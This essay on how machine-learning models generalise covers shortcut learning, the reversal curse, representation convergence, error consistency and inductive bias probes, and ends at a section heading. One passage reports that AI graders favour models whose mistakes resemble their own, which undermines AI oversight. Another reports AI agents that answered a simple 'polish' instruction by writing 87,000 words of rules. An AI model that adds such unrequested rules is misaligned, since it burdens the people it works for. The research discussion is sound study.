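In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape about 96 per cent of the time. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, chose the shape only 22 per cent of the time and would call the cat an elephant. In ordinary photographs the two cues nearly always agree, so testing a classifier on them can't show which cue it uses.

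The researchers then repainted the training photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated what was in the picture. When trained on these images, the same type of network chose the shape 81 per cent of the time. It could have used shape all along, but didn't need to with ordinary photographs. The original result no longer describes the best systems. By 2023, a much larger Google model was choosing the shape 87 per cent of the time.

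Relying on texture is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model picks up a cue that works in training but fails when conditions change. In another well-known case, a classifier that has to tell water birds from land birds goes by whether there is water in the background, since a blue background is much simpler to detect than a webbed foot. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) attributes such shortcuts to the same preference for simple rules that helps networks generalise.

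Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tried to work out when a network will take the shortcut. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training data in as few bits as possible. The learner pays a fixed cost to describe its rule, and then a further cost for each example, which is higher if the rule predicts badly. For N examples the total is

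L + N × D,

where L is the length of the rule and D is the average number of extra bits per example. Suppose three rules are available for classifying birds. One uses the background and has L = 100 and D = 0.5. Another uses the bird's body and has L = 1,100 and D = 0.1. The last uses the body together with details that reveal where each photograph was taken, because some places have more water birds, and it has L = 10,100 and D = 0. These numbers are invented, but they show how the best choice changes with the amount of data.

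| Photographs | Background only | Body only | Body and location | Shortest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 1,200 | 10,100 | Background only |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | 2,100 | 10,100 | Body only |
| 1,000,000 | 500,100 | 101,100 | 10,100 | Body and location |

More data can lead a learner to drop one bad rule and later adopt another. With few photographs, the learner can identify the bird well enough from the background, and a better rule doesn't improve the results enough to justify its extra length. With more photographs, the learner switches to the bird's body, which will also work in new places. With a huge number, learning the peculiarities of each location becomes worthwhile, and these may mislead the model in new places.

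Marty and colleagues tested the theory on pictures of handwritten digits, to which they added misleading colours and small watermarks. The networks moved from one feature to another in the order the theory predicted. This is encouraging for predicting how models will generalise, but the researchers had designed the task and knew which features a network might use. Nobody knows all the features that a language model trained on trillions of words might use.

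### A hundred models with the same score

Even models with the same design and training data can learn different rules. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies began with the same pretrained network and differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples.

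On the standard test, the copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. Any two of them gave the same answer to about 93 per cent of the questions, so even comparing their answers one by one would have suggested that they were nearly interchangeable.

The researchers then tested the copies on sentences that a model relying on shortcuts would get wrong. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although both sentences contain the same words. Accuracy on questions like this ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 per cent and averaged 19 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Most copies had apparently learned that a sentence follows from another if all its words appear in the other one. That is usually true in the training data, so a copy could score as well on the standard test by using this rule as by paying attention to grammar.

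Later researchers found a pattern in this variation. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes their finding that some of the copies used grammar with relative success, while others treated a sentence more or less as an unordered bag of words. The two groups also occupied separate regions of the space of possible weights. Training moves a network gradually towards fewer errors, and small chance differences early on can determine which region it ends up in.

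McCoy and colleagues contrast this with children, who hear very different sentences as they grow up but end up with much the same grammar. They suggest that networks would vary less if they had stronger biases, or if their training data covered more kinds of sentence. Current models interpret the sentences about doctors and lawyers correctly, so this particular failure is out of date. But a company usually releases only one trained copy of its largest model, so customers can't tell which of its behaviours would be different if it had been trained again.

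### Why rare answers are harder

Language models are trained first and longest to predict text, which biases them towards text that is likely to occur. In 2023 Thomas McCoy and colleagues showed that this bias affects even tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. It got 51 per cent right when the decoded message was a likely sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. Both kinds of message are equally easy for a person who decodes them letter by letter.

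A model that decoded perfectly would not need information about how likely the answer is. But suppose its decoding is slightly unreliable and supports the correct word 20 times as strongly as a similar word, while the similar word is 50 times more common. Combining the two ratios favours the wrong word by 50 to 20, or 2.5 to 1. This method is sensible for reading bad handwriting, where the more common word is usually right, but it can cause errors when the message is unusual.

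How common the task is also matters. GPT-4 was much better at a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, which people often use online to hide spoilers, than at the same cipher with a different shift. It was also better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

The group repeated the tests in 2024 on o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. The model decoded about 92 per cent of the most likely messages and 47 per cent of the least likely. Reasoning helped a great deal, but the probability of a message still affected accuracy. A model that can write and run a program can now avoid this problem on similar tasks. The bias is more worrying in work that a program can't do, such as summarising a contract with one very unusual clause.

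### Facts that work in only one direction

Someone who learns that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother also learns who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, but a language model can learn the first fact without the second. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this problem the reversal curse in 2023. They found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33 per cent of the time.

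Celebrities appear in far more text than their parents do, which could explain some of the difference. The researchers therefore also fine-tuned models on invented people, about whom there was no other text. Models trained to give a person's description after their name could almost never give the name from the description. Training on "A is B" makes B more likely after A but doesn't automatically make A more likely after B, so a model can learn to complete the statement in one direction without learning a fact it can use in both.

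Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, gave people and models the same new facts to learn. The facts came from an invented ranking of Einstein, Elvis Presley and three American presidents by chess skill. Learners judged true-or-false statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better at chess than Einstein", and found out whether they were right. The two names always came in the same order. The test then reversed the names. It also included statements about people who weren't neighbours, which learners had to judge by combining several facts.

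The researchers recruited 72 people and kept the 54 who learned the original statements well. These people got about 88 per cent of the test right. Three models from 2023 and 2024, each with around 70 billion weights, got about 76 per cent after fine-tuning. The models recalled the original statements perfectly but did no better than chance on reversed statements.

More than half of the 54 people said they had put the names into a single ranking while learning, though nobody had asked them to. A ranking let them read off any answer, in either direction, and people who used one were about 10 points more accurate in the test. Fine-tuning made the models better at completing the statements they saw, which does not require a ranking.

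The models did better when the researchers put all the statements in the prompt instead, though still not as well as people. When the prompt contained the finished ranking, the one model they tested this way was almost perfect. The models could reason well enough with facts in a convenient form, so the weakness was in what they did with the facts during training.

The comparison somewhat favours people, because the researchers excluded those who learned badly. It also tested only a low-compute form of fine-tuning on a handful of sentences. Developers usually teach a model new facts in other ways, and they can include the same fact in many wordings and in both directions. A current model that answers both questions about Tom Cruise and Mary Lee Pfeiffer may therefore have learned two separate facts. Models still showed the reversal curse in 2025 for facts they learned by fine-tuning in one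 direction, but it is much less of a problem for facts that are common online or already in the prompt.

### Practising what a program can mark

The most recent source of bias is reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of the improvement in the best models. It works best in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a model can practise millions of times without a human marking its answers.

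In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Lee (2026) compares the result to a problem that robot designers call the sim-to-real gap. A robot can learn to walk in a simulation and then walk on a real floor, because floors are easy to simulate. Teaching a robot to use a hammer this way is much harder. If the simulation gets the grip or the friction slightly wrong, the robot may learn a technique that works only in the simulation.

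Lee argues that office work has a similar gap. Code runs by the same rules in training as it does in use, and a proof that passes the checks of the proof-checking language Lean is likely to satisfy mathematicians too. So in these fields, the skills a model practises in training carry over almost completely. But a salesperson has to deal with customers, whom nobody can simulate accurately. Lee uses this difference to explain why AI has transformed programming and mathematics much faster than law or architecture, and doubts the common prediction that it will massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028.

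This would help an observer make rough predictions by asking how accurately a developer could reproduce a task in training, rather than how hard the task is for people. The observer would then not be surprised by a model that is excellent at proving a difficult theorem but poor at judging whether a client is about to leave. The idea is less helpful within a single profession, where some tasks are easy to check and others aren't. Lee also developed it partly to explain progress that had already happened, so its predictions about other professions will be a better test of it.

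Language models have improved faster at mathematics and programming than at matching people's everyday judgements, such as how much someone is to blame for an accident. Wu and colleagues suggest a similar reason for this, which is that judging blame is hard to practise because there is no answer key. But the models they tested also did badly at matching people's judgements about how objects move, even though those questions often have checkable answers. Here they suggest that the difficulty is in working out from pictures and videos what the objects are like and what they are doing.

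## Do machines generalise more like people as they improve?

Companies have since replaced most of the models whose odd failures appear in earlier sections. If each new model generalises a little more like a person, we may eventually be able to judge machines' abilities as we judge one another's. Someone who saw a model solve hard physics problems could then safely assume it can do arithmetic.

"More like a person" can mean that a model represents the world internally as people do, scores as well as people, or gets the same questions wrong. A model can do any one of these without the others, and they aren't equally useful for predicting what else it will know or do.

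### Do networks come to see the same things as similar?

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation of that input. We can compare two networks by checking whether they give similar numbers to the same pairs of inputs. For example, if one network gives a dog and a wolf nearly the same numbers and a teapot very different ones, we can check whether the other does too. We can't compare the lists directly, because the fiftieth number in one network's list doesn't correspond to the fiftieth in the other's.

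Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared networks in this way. They measure how similar two inputs are to a network f by the inner product of their representations:

K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩

To measure how similar two inputs are in a network, the researchers multiply the network's two lists of numbers for those inputs, number by number, and add up the results. They use this to find each input's k nearest neighbours in each network, then calculate the share of neighbours that the two networks have in common. If k is 10 and the networks share four of a photograph's neighbours, the score for that photograph is 0.4. The networks' alignment is the average score over all inputs.

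Among 78 vision models, those that could do more visual tasks were more aligned with one another. In a second comparison, vision models received only pictures from Wikipedia and language models received only the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as similar belonged to pictures that the vision models also represented as similar.

Huh and colleagues suggest that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the reality that produces both words and pictures. They named the hypothesis after Plato's comparison of what we perceive to shadows on the wall of a cave. Few representations work well for many tasks, so training a network on more tasks leaves fewer that it could learn. Larger networks are also more likely to be able to express the best representation, and their bias towards simplicity should keep them from learning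 needlessly complicated ones.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a related idea called the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that a few quantities can summarise what matters about much of the world, and that any capable learner will find roughly the same summaries. For example, a few quantities such as temperature and pressure capture nearly everything about the gas molecules in a balloon that matters to the rest of the room. If the hypothesis is true, we have a reason to expect machines to share our concepts of trees and chairs. It less clearly covers concepts such as a fair price, which depend more on people than on physics.

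The convergence that Huh and colleagues measured is far from complete. The alignment between language and vision models reached only 0.16, which means that the models agreed on about 1.6 of the ten nearest neighbours of each picture and its caption. That is far more than chance, since unrelated networks would score about 0.01 (10/1,023) on the 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions used. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is a lot.

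Other measures have exaggerated the trend. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that larger networks can look more similar just because they are larger. They represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which raises the similarity expected by chance on some measures. They also have more layers, which gives more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report only the best-matching pair. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and counted only the similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced.

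The correction greatly weakened the trend on measures that compare all the similarities at once. On one of these, centred kernel alignment (CKA), the correlation between alignment and a language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while on the nearest-neighbour measure it stayed at about 0.85. Better models therefore seem to be more alike in which things they place close together, but there is little evidence that they are more alike in how they arrange everything.

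Even perfect agreement about neighbours wouldn't prove that two networks had learned the same concept. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. Suppose part of a network becomes active whenever the picture shows a horse. It may represent "a horse" or "a horse, or a cow on a dark night". We can't tell which from a set of pictures with no cows at night, just as we can't tell from 2, 4, 8 whether the rule is doubling.

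Networks can also represent a question similarly and then process it differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 questions to language models from eight families. They split each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first tell from the representation whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models was 0.875 out of 1 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models were also more alike on questions that most of them failed (0.897) than on questions that most of them solved (0.830), although mathematics showed the opposite pattern.

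The exact figures don't mean much, because they come from CKA, one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues criticise, and untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 on it. But the nearest-neighbour measure also showed more similarity on the failed questions, so similar representations are not a reliable sign of a shared method that works.

### The same score with different mistakes

Vision provides the clearest case of machines catching up with people. In 2018, image classifiers did far worse than people on distorted pictures. *LAION-C* (2025) tested newer models on artificial distortions that were probably not in their training data. People still beat most models on mosaic and glitched images, but the best models did as well as people or slightly better. The models were usually more accurate than people when the distortion covered part of the picture or changed its brightness.

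But two systems with the same score can fail on completely different pictures. In 2020, Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann proposed a measure of this called error consistency. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, explain how it works. Suppose a person and a machine each get 90 per cent of the questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right on 81 per cent of the questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they will match on 82 per cent by chance. Error consistency is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they actually reach:

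κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often they are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is how often this would happen by chance. If they match on 91 per cent of the questions, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.5. The table shows how well someone could predict the machine's mistakes from the person's at different values of κ. The machine's accuracy is 90 per cent in every row.

| Error consistency | Machine's failure rate where the person fails | Machine's failure rate where the person succeeds |
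|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

We can use a person's errors to predict a machine's only if the two make similar errors. In the first row, the machine is exactly as accurate as the person, but knowing which questions the person finds hard doesn't help predict which ones the machine will fail. The version of ChatGPT that Dreyfuss and Raux tested on mathematics problems was close to this case. Similar representations help with prediction only if they lead to similar errors. Similar accuracy is enough only to predict the machine's average score on more questions of the same kind.

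Some evidence suggests that machines' errors can become more like people's. A 2021 study by Geirhos and others, cited by Goel and colleagues, found an early trend towards human-like mistakes in vision models trained on a lot of data. Researchers can also train language models to make such mistakes. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni taught people and a small neural network an invented language. A learner who knew that "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant "three times" had to work out what "dax fep" meant. People and the network each got about 80 per cent of such phrases right, and the network also made some of the mistakes typical of people.

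This was an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's doubts that neural networks could be systematic, but the network had been trained on a long series of similar invented languages, with people's typical mistakes mixed into the training answers. It still failed completely on some sentences that were longer or more complex than those in its training.

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, started with an ordinary language model, Google's Gemma 7B. In their task, which earlier researchers had given to people, a learner sees sets of objects of different sizes, colours and shapes and has to work out which ones are "wudsy". The hidden rule might be "blue or small, but not both". The learner is told the right answers after each set.

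Loo and colleagues fine-tuned the model on how many people had called each object wudsy. It then explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in people's answers to new sequences of objects, more than the Bayesian models that had previously fitted those answers best. It tended to make mistakes at the same points as people, such as when a new example ruled out the most obvious rule so far.

They also fine-tuned a copy on the correct answers rather than people's answers. This copy was right 92.7 per cent of the time towards the end of each sequence, which made it more accurate than the one trained on people's answers, but it explained only 57.6 per cent of the variance in people's answers. That was still more than the model had explained before fine-tuning, partly because people also learn many of the rules. So a model can come to answer somewhat more like people just by becoming more accurate,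 but past a certain point the two goals conflict, and developers usually train for the right answer where there is one.

The resemblance to people also had limits. It carried over to 20 rules that the researchers had left out of the fine-tuning, but these used the same logical parts as the other rules. On a rule about the most common colour, the fine-tuned model behaved almost exactly like the original. Training it on a rule about the least common colour raised the variance explained on the most-common-colour rule from zero to only 22 per cent. To predict how closely the model would resemble people on a new rule, we would therefore need to know which rules it had been trained on.

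### Models that resemble one another

Some of the best evidence against convergence with people comes from tasks with no right answer. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 language models what came to mind for abstract words. Asked about "art", a person might mention a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the models' responses into four categories: the senses and movement, feelings and other inner states, social life, and associations with other words. They then compared the frequency of each category for each word with results from an earlier study of people.

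The best model's correlation with people was about 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. In a second experiment, with different words and categories, the correlations were 0.33 and 0.91. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, all of which relied too much on word associations and mentioned feelings too rarely. Larger models weren't reliably closer to people, and models from different companies were much closer to one another than to people.

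The 0.97 figure makes the gap look a little larger than it is, because it compares group averages, and one person's answers would match a group's less well. Still, a simple lack of knowledge does not easily explain the result. When the researchers asked the models to rate how strongly words related to emotion, colour and twelve other dimensions, the best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, against about 0.89 between people, and larger models did better. The models could say which words involve emotion when asked, but this had little effect on what they wrote freely, and GPT-4o had similar trouble with rhyme.

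Ranjan and Odegaard (2025), in *Psychological Imagination Networks Show Cross-Population Centrality and Clustering Alignment in Humans*, analysed how people in Florida, Poland and London rated the vividness of scenes and sensations they imagined, such as a rising sun or the smell of fresh paint. They linked items whose ratings were correlated after controlling for all the other ratings, and looked for clusters. On the questionnaire about sensations, people's clusters matched the senses almost perfectly, with scores between 0.87 and 1 on a scale where 0 is chance. Ratings from six open language models mostly formed one big cluster, with a median score of 0, and the larger models scored no higher.

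This is weaker evidence than the study of abstract words. A language model's rating of how vividly it imagines fresh paint is hard to interpret. The researchers also told some copies of each model that they had no mental images, and others that theirs were as vivid as real sight, to get a varied population. These instructions push all of a copy's ratings up or down together, which could itself help produce a single cluster.

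Goel and colleagues found that language models also make more similar mistakes as they improve. Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even if the answers are different, so they refined it into a measure called CAPA, which is based on how likely two models are to choose the same option. Like error consistency, CAPA subtracts the agreement expected by chance. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy on multiple-choice tests and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

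Errors in the answer keys may explain part of this, because good models will tend to agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong. The models are also old now, and the study didn't compare them with people. But if the trend continues, observers could also use earlier models' mistakes to predict those of a new model, much as teachers learn from past students which mistakes to expect.

But shared mistakes are a problem when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had language models grade answers without seeing the correct ones. A large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right, but only 67 per cent of those from a Llama model that was more accurate. Across nine graders, models got higher marks when their mistakes were similar to the grader's, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Using one model to look for another's weaknesses will therefore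 tend to miss those the two share.

### How jagged are current models?

In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. Her examples include models that failed simple word problems after researchers at Apple added irrelevant details. In one problem, which asks how many kiwis a boy has, the added detail is that five of them are "a bit smaller than average". Mitchell still called AI an "alien intelligence" in an August 2026 interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, and recommended testing it with methods that psychologists use on babies and animals.

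Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique. We would expect a better career from a student who also does well but practises for only 100 hours. His claim is partly about how much practice a model needs, so a high test score doesn't refute it.

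FrontierMath is a set of hundreds of mathematics problems, ranging from undergraduate to research level. Models had reached 94 per cent on it by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts. Memorising the answers to standard exercises could hardly explain this score alone, especially as AI has also proved major theorems that nobody had proved before.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as design and video work, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is a large gain in thirteen months, but even the best model fell short of the professional on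 most projects.

ARC-AGI, a series of tests started by the AI researcher François Chollet, is closer to what Sutskever and Mitchell have in mind. Its first two versions consist of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a new rule from a few examples. Models scored in the low single figures, in per cent, on the second version when it came out in March 2025, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached about 85 per cent in February 2026. The third version, released in March 2026, uses small games that come without instructions. Human testers could solve all of them, while the leading models scored below 1 per cent at launch, on a scale that also penalises wasted moves. Those scores are too old to show how the models of December 2026 would do.

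These results fit Sutskever's view that models do badly on a new kind of task until they have had a lot of practice. But each version's designers chose tasks that people could do and models at the time couldn't, so a large gap at launch was more or less guaranteed. The speed with which models closed the gap on the second version is better evidence, and suggests this kind of weakness doesn't last long.

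No single person would do well on all these tests either. Most mathematicians would struggle with FrontierMath problems outside their own field, and few freelancers can both design a building and edit a film. Even on the second version of ARC-AGI, where at least two people had solved each puzzle, the average test-taker got only about 60 per cent. When we compare a model with "people" on these tests, we are often comparing it with many different specialists. People's abilities are jagged too, but we are used to the pattern, so we expect an architect to be able to read a floor plan but not to edit a film.

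Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, thinks the pattern of AI abilities has changed. In April 2025 he wrote that the best models were a "Jagged AGI", superhuman at some tasks but too unreliable to use without human expertise (quoted in Willison, 2025). In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. He thinks the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or made-up facts.

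For example, Mollick asked Fable to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It built a website covering 35 major works, and Mollick found no major errors when he checked it with the help of other AI models. But the first version was joyless, and when he asked for something beautiful, Fable made a children's game about ringing bells. It also wrote confident readings of poems that didn't take into account what Auden had said about them. Fable could fix each problem in minutes, but only after Mollick had noticed it.

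Another of his experiments went wrong in a different way. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026) that he had Fable lead a group of AI agents that built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days. The quality was uneven, so he told Fable to stop making new worlds and polish the existing ones. A few days later he found that the agents had set up a bureaucracy with 87,000 words of rules to carry out this instruction.

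People make some of these mistakes too. Many scholars have designed courses that are accurate but joyless, and many managers have written too many rules. Such failures may surprise us less than a model that can prove theorems but can't count kiwis. But they are harder for a user to notice, because questions of taste have no agreed answers to check against, and someone who doesn't know Auden's work could easily accept a confident misreading of one of his poems. Mollick's evidence is also limited to one expert's experience with tasks he chose himself. The Remote Labor Index could provide a broader test if its graders recorded why each project fell short, so that simple errors, such as a missing file, could be separated from failures of taste, such as an ugly design.

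## How can we find out which rule a model has learned?

Working out a model's rule from its scores and mistakes is hard, because several rules usually fit them. Researchers can investigate more directly by giving a model a few examples of a new task and watching how it fills in the rest, looking inside the network to see how it calculates, or tracing a behaviour back to the training data. So far these methods work best on small networks, and they often explain what a model did better than they predict what it will do.

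### Watching a model guess

If someone sees 2, 4, 8 and continues with 16, we learn that they prefer doubling to the other rules that fit. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a test called the inductive bias probe. It checks whether a network has learned a particular "world model", here meaning a set of underlying states that the data depend on. In the board game Othello, for example, a network may see only lists of moves, but the state is the arrangement of discs on the board.

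By the no-free-lunch theorem, no learner can guess well from a few examples whatever the rule is, so the rules that a learner tends to guess reveal its bias. The probe has four steps:

1. Postulate a set of states and a function φ that assigns each input x to a state φ(x).
2. Generate many small datasets in which an input's label depends only on its state. In the simplest version, a coin toss gives each state the label 0 or 1.
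3. Adapt a fresh copy of the model to each dataset D, usually by fine-tuning. Call the resulting predictor m_D.
4. Ask each predictor about inputs that were not in its dataset, and compare its answers for pairs of inputs.

Two measures summarise the comparison. R-IB, the inductive bias towards respecting state, is the probability that a predictor gives the same answer to two inputs in the same state. D-IB, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, is the probability that it gives different answers to two inputs in different states.

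R-IB = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = P(m_D(x) ≠ m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

For example, suppose a counter starts on square 1 of a line with two squares, and each input is a list of moves. "Stay" and "right, left" both leave the counter on square 1, while "right" and "right, stay" leave it on square 2. We adapt the model to four datasets, one for each way of labelling the two squares, and get these predictions:

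| Labels for squares 1 and 2 | Stay | Right, left | Right | Right, stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each row has two pairs of inputs in the same state. The predictions match in six of these eight pairs, so R-IB is 0.75. Each row also has four pairs in different states, and the predictions differ in eight of these sixteen, so D-IB is 0.5. A model that tracked the square perfectly would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5, because the two squares have the same label in half of the datasets. A model that always answered 0 would also have an R-IB of 1, but its D-IB would be 0, which is why the probe needs both measures. Vafa and colleagues rescale their results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, so their figures aren't directly comparable with these.

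### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

In the paper's best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicted planets' orbits had also learned Newton's laws. Kepler could predict the planets' positions without them, from the fact that planets move in ellipses, but Newton's laws also explained the ellipses and applied to many other problems.

Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on planet positions from ten million simulated solar systems. On new solar systems, the 109-million-weight model predicted a planet's next position with a squared error about 6,000 times smaller than if it had repeated the planet's last position.

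The researchers then ran the probe with 100 small datasets whose labels were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states. They also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

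where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. After seeing the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest badly.

In a larger version with thousands of solar systems, a program searched for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions. It ran on five samples and found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the forces came instead from a simple predictor with access to the true states, the program found Newton's law every time.

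Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. A safer conclusion is that no simple law fitted its predictions, because a search that fits noise will also find a different formula for each sample. Either way, it would have been wrong to infer from the accurate orbits that the network could easily learn about forces.

The researchers also tested networks on two simpler worlds. In one, the lattice world, a counter moves along a line of five squares. In the other, the network receives lists of moves from Othello games. The table shows results for a transformer and for an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time. The researchers applied the probe to the "untrained" networks without first training them to predict moves.

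| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Both trained networks nearly always predicted legal moves. In Othello, the transformer's top prediction was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. Yet learning to predict moves did not make the transformer better at treating identical boards alike, and made it worse at telling different boards apart.

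This seems to be because two different boards can have the same legal moves. The trained transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones. A network fine-tuned to reproduce the whole board often put discs in the wrong places, but its board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. A network that only has to predict moves can ignore any disc that doesn't affect them. An observer who knows this could predict which boards the network will tend to confuse.

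### How reliable is the probe?

The probe can test only the states that a researcher thinks of. A low score shows that the model doesn't use those states in the expected way, but it doesn't show what the model uses instead. Vafa and colleagues thought of checking legal moves in Othello because the rules of the game define them. Nobody has a similar list of states for most of what people ask a language model to do, such as advising someone on a difficult conversation.

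The scores also depend on the number of examples used for fine-tuning. When the researchers increased the number in each Othello dataset from 10 to 500, the transformer's R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85. Changing the number of training steps had much less effect. The probe's results for one amount of data may therefore not hold for other amounts.

The evidence that the probe predicts later learning also has a problem. The researchers fine-tuned ten networks on three new Othello tasks, such as judging whether a board has more black or white discs. They compared the networks' accuracy with a combined probe score, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), and reported correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96. They took these as evidence that networks with better probe scores learn new tasks better, but they left out the signs. The scores in the paper's tables give negative correlations for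 all three tasks, so networks with higher combined scores tended to do worse.

A single untrained network accounts for much of this. Its D-IB of 0.99 gave it an enormous combined score, but it was among the worst at every task. R-IB alone correlates positively with accuracy, at about 0.5 to 0.8. This is some evidence that the probe can predict which models will learn a new task well, but it comes from only ten networks and one game.

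The networks were also small and built for one purpose. Vafa and colleagues tried a limited version of the force test on three general-purpose models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. Most predictions were poor, but the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models first had to recognise them. These models must have read about Newton's law many times, and the test doesn't show whether they could have used it if asked.

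Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) think the orbit network failed because of how it received the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. At the start of training, the network treated neighbouring bins as no more related than distant ones. By the end it had learned only roughly which bins were close together, so it could hardly have inferred a force that depends on distance.

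Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks exact coordinates, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They then tried to read physical quantities from the networks' internal numbers with a linear formula. The results depended on how many past positions a network was given. With 100 positions, the formula recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, it recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough to apply Newton's laws, because together they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving.

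So a small design choice determined whether the network resembled Kepler or Newton. The Kepler-like network predicted more accurately, so picking the network with the best score would have meant picking the one with less physics in it. However, a network can contain a quantity without using it, and Liu and colleagues didn't run the inductive bias probe on their networks, so we don't know whether the Newton-like one would learn new tasks about forces more easily.

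### Two ways to add on a clock

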